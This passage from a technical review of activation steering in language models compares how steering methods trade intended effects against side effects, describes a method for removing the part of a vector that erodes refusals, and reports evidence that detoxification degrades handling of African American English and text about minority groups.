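| Difference-in-means, projected out | −0.66, 0.31, 0.49 | 5.22, 5.46, 6.76 |
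| The same with a constant shift | −0.96, 0.32, 1.16 | 2.00, 4.08, 2.09 |
| Difference-in-means, added | 0.04, 0.77, 0.23 | −0.41, 4.14, −0.05 |
| Main direction of variation, added | −0.79, 1.71, 0.57 | 1.77, 2.12, 5.18 |
| LAT, added at a series of layers | −0.31, 0.19, 0.89 | 7.05, 1.40, 8.70 |

On each model, the best method for hallucination differed from the best one for bias. LAT (linear artificial tomography) had the highest ratio for bias on Gemma and Qwen but the lowest on Llama. Its high ratios came from small improvements with very small side effects.

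The direction of a side effect could also differ between models and between methods. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When the researchers steered Llama against invented facts, one method also made it contradict its source text less often, while another made it do so more often. Side effects found in one model are therefore a poor guide to what the same procedure will do to another.

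By default, the researchers rejected directions that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. Gating then reduced entanglement for harmfulness and hallucination but worked poorly for bias. This is probably because the bias questions resemble ordinary requests, so the gate opened too often. Abusive text is easier to tell from ordinary requests, so a toxicity gate may work better, but the study did not include toxicity removal.

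### Taking the side effect out of the vector

Researchers can sometimes remove part of a steering vector's side effect and keep most of its intended effect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied vectors that change how a model talks about accepting correction, seeking power or being self-aware. These vectors also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The ICML 2026 abstract of the work, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, attributes this side effect to a component that contributes little to the intended effect.

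Their method learns a direction r of length one and projects it out of the steering vector v, leaving the activations themselves alone:

v' = v − (v·r)r

The general formula then rescales v' to the length of v. An optimiser searches for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. On prompts where steering should work, the output must stay close to what the original vector produces, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering.

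This table shows the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, averaged over behaviours and test conditions:

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought all three models to near or below their unsteered level. The new vectors kept an average of 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect, in the order of the table. The values above 100% could come from the rescaling, which lengthens what remains of the vector. False refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by up to about four percentage points compared with the original vector.

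However, Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the steering effect and with appropriate refusal. When they dropped both limits in a test on Llama, false refusals were 50 points above the unsteered level and the intended effect reversed.

The same recipe could in principle keep a toxicity vector from affecting a dialect or the model's ability to quote, though they didn't test this. Suppose the toxicity vector is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is the abuse component. If dialect lies along (0, 1), removing that direction from the vector leaves (0.8, 0), with the abuse component intact. If dialect lies along (0.6, 0.8) instead, removing it leaves only about (0.22, −0.17). Restoring the vector's original length would multiply what remains by about 3.6, including any unwanted parts.

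### Text by and about minority groups

Dialect is a practical concern because older detoxification methods made models worse at handling it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, the forerunner of steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

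Detoxification also made the models worse at African American English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in this dialect as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. After detoxification with another method, GeDi, at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the detoxified models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's also gave lower ratings for topic, fluency and style when the prompts were in African American English, though there were only 50 prompts per dialect.

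Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minorities being attacked. Any method that learns from such labels, including difference-in-means, will tend to treat the dialect and the identity words as toxic.

Fluency scores can fail to show this harm. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations from detoxified models, and the ratings differed from the ordinary model's by at most 1% for comprehensibility, 4% for grammar and 1% for consistency with the prompt. Yet the models retrained on filtered data had become worse at predicting text by and about some groups. The loss was larger for tweets in African American English than for those in White-Aligned English. It was also larger for sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, although the original model had predicted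 both about equally well. Among ethnic groups, the loss was largest for text about Hispanic Americans.

Average perplexity can hide even severe bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for methods that filter a model's output. Suppose a filter rejects 99% of a model's texts about women. Each such text remains at least a hundredth as likely as before, so its log-probability falls by at most log 100, or about 4.6. Over 100 tokens, that is 0.046 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. A steering vector that made the same texts a hundred times less likely would have the same effect on perplexity and stay within the 5% limit that two of the gated-steering studies used.

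Once a model has been strongly detoxified, lowering its toxicity scores further could mean removing mentions of gay people, with little effect on abuse. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless.

Makarov warns that detoxification can damage harmless text by or about minority groups, but acknowledges not having measured this for the steering methods in the October 2026 study. Searches found no recent test of a detoxification vector on such text.

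The nearest recent experiment steers dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six instruction-tuned models, of 14 to 70 billion parameters, all assigned higher probability to Standard American English continuations, even after a tweet in African American English. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between 7,000 tweets and their Standard American English translations, then added the resulting direction at four layers. In a multiple-choice test with African American English contexts, steering raised the share of matching continuations the models picked from 30%–44% to 50%–66%.

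The side effects were mostly small. Perplexity on Standard American English rose by less than 5% in five of the six models and by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on MMLU and maths problems changed by at most 2.5 points. Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one the better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%.

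A single direction can therefore shift a model toward African American English without much other damage, and a toxicity vector that partly points the opposite way could shift it away with as little other damage. An easy check would be to measure the cosine between the two vectors, then apply the toxicity vector to harmless tweets from the paired collection and see whether perplexity rises more on the originals than on their translations.
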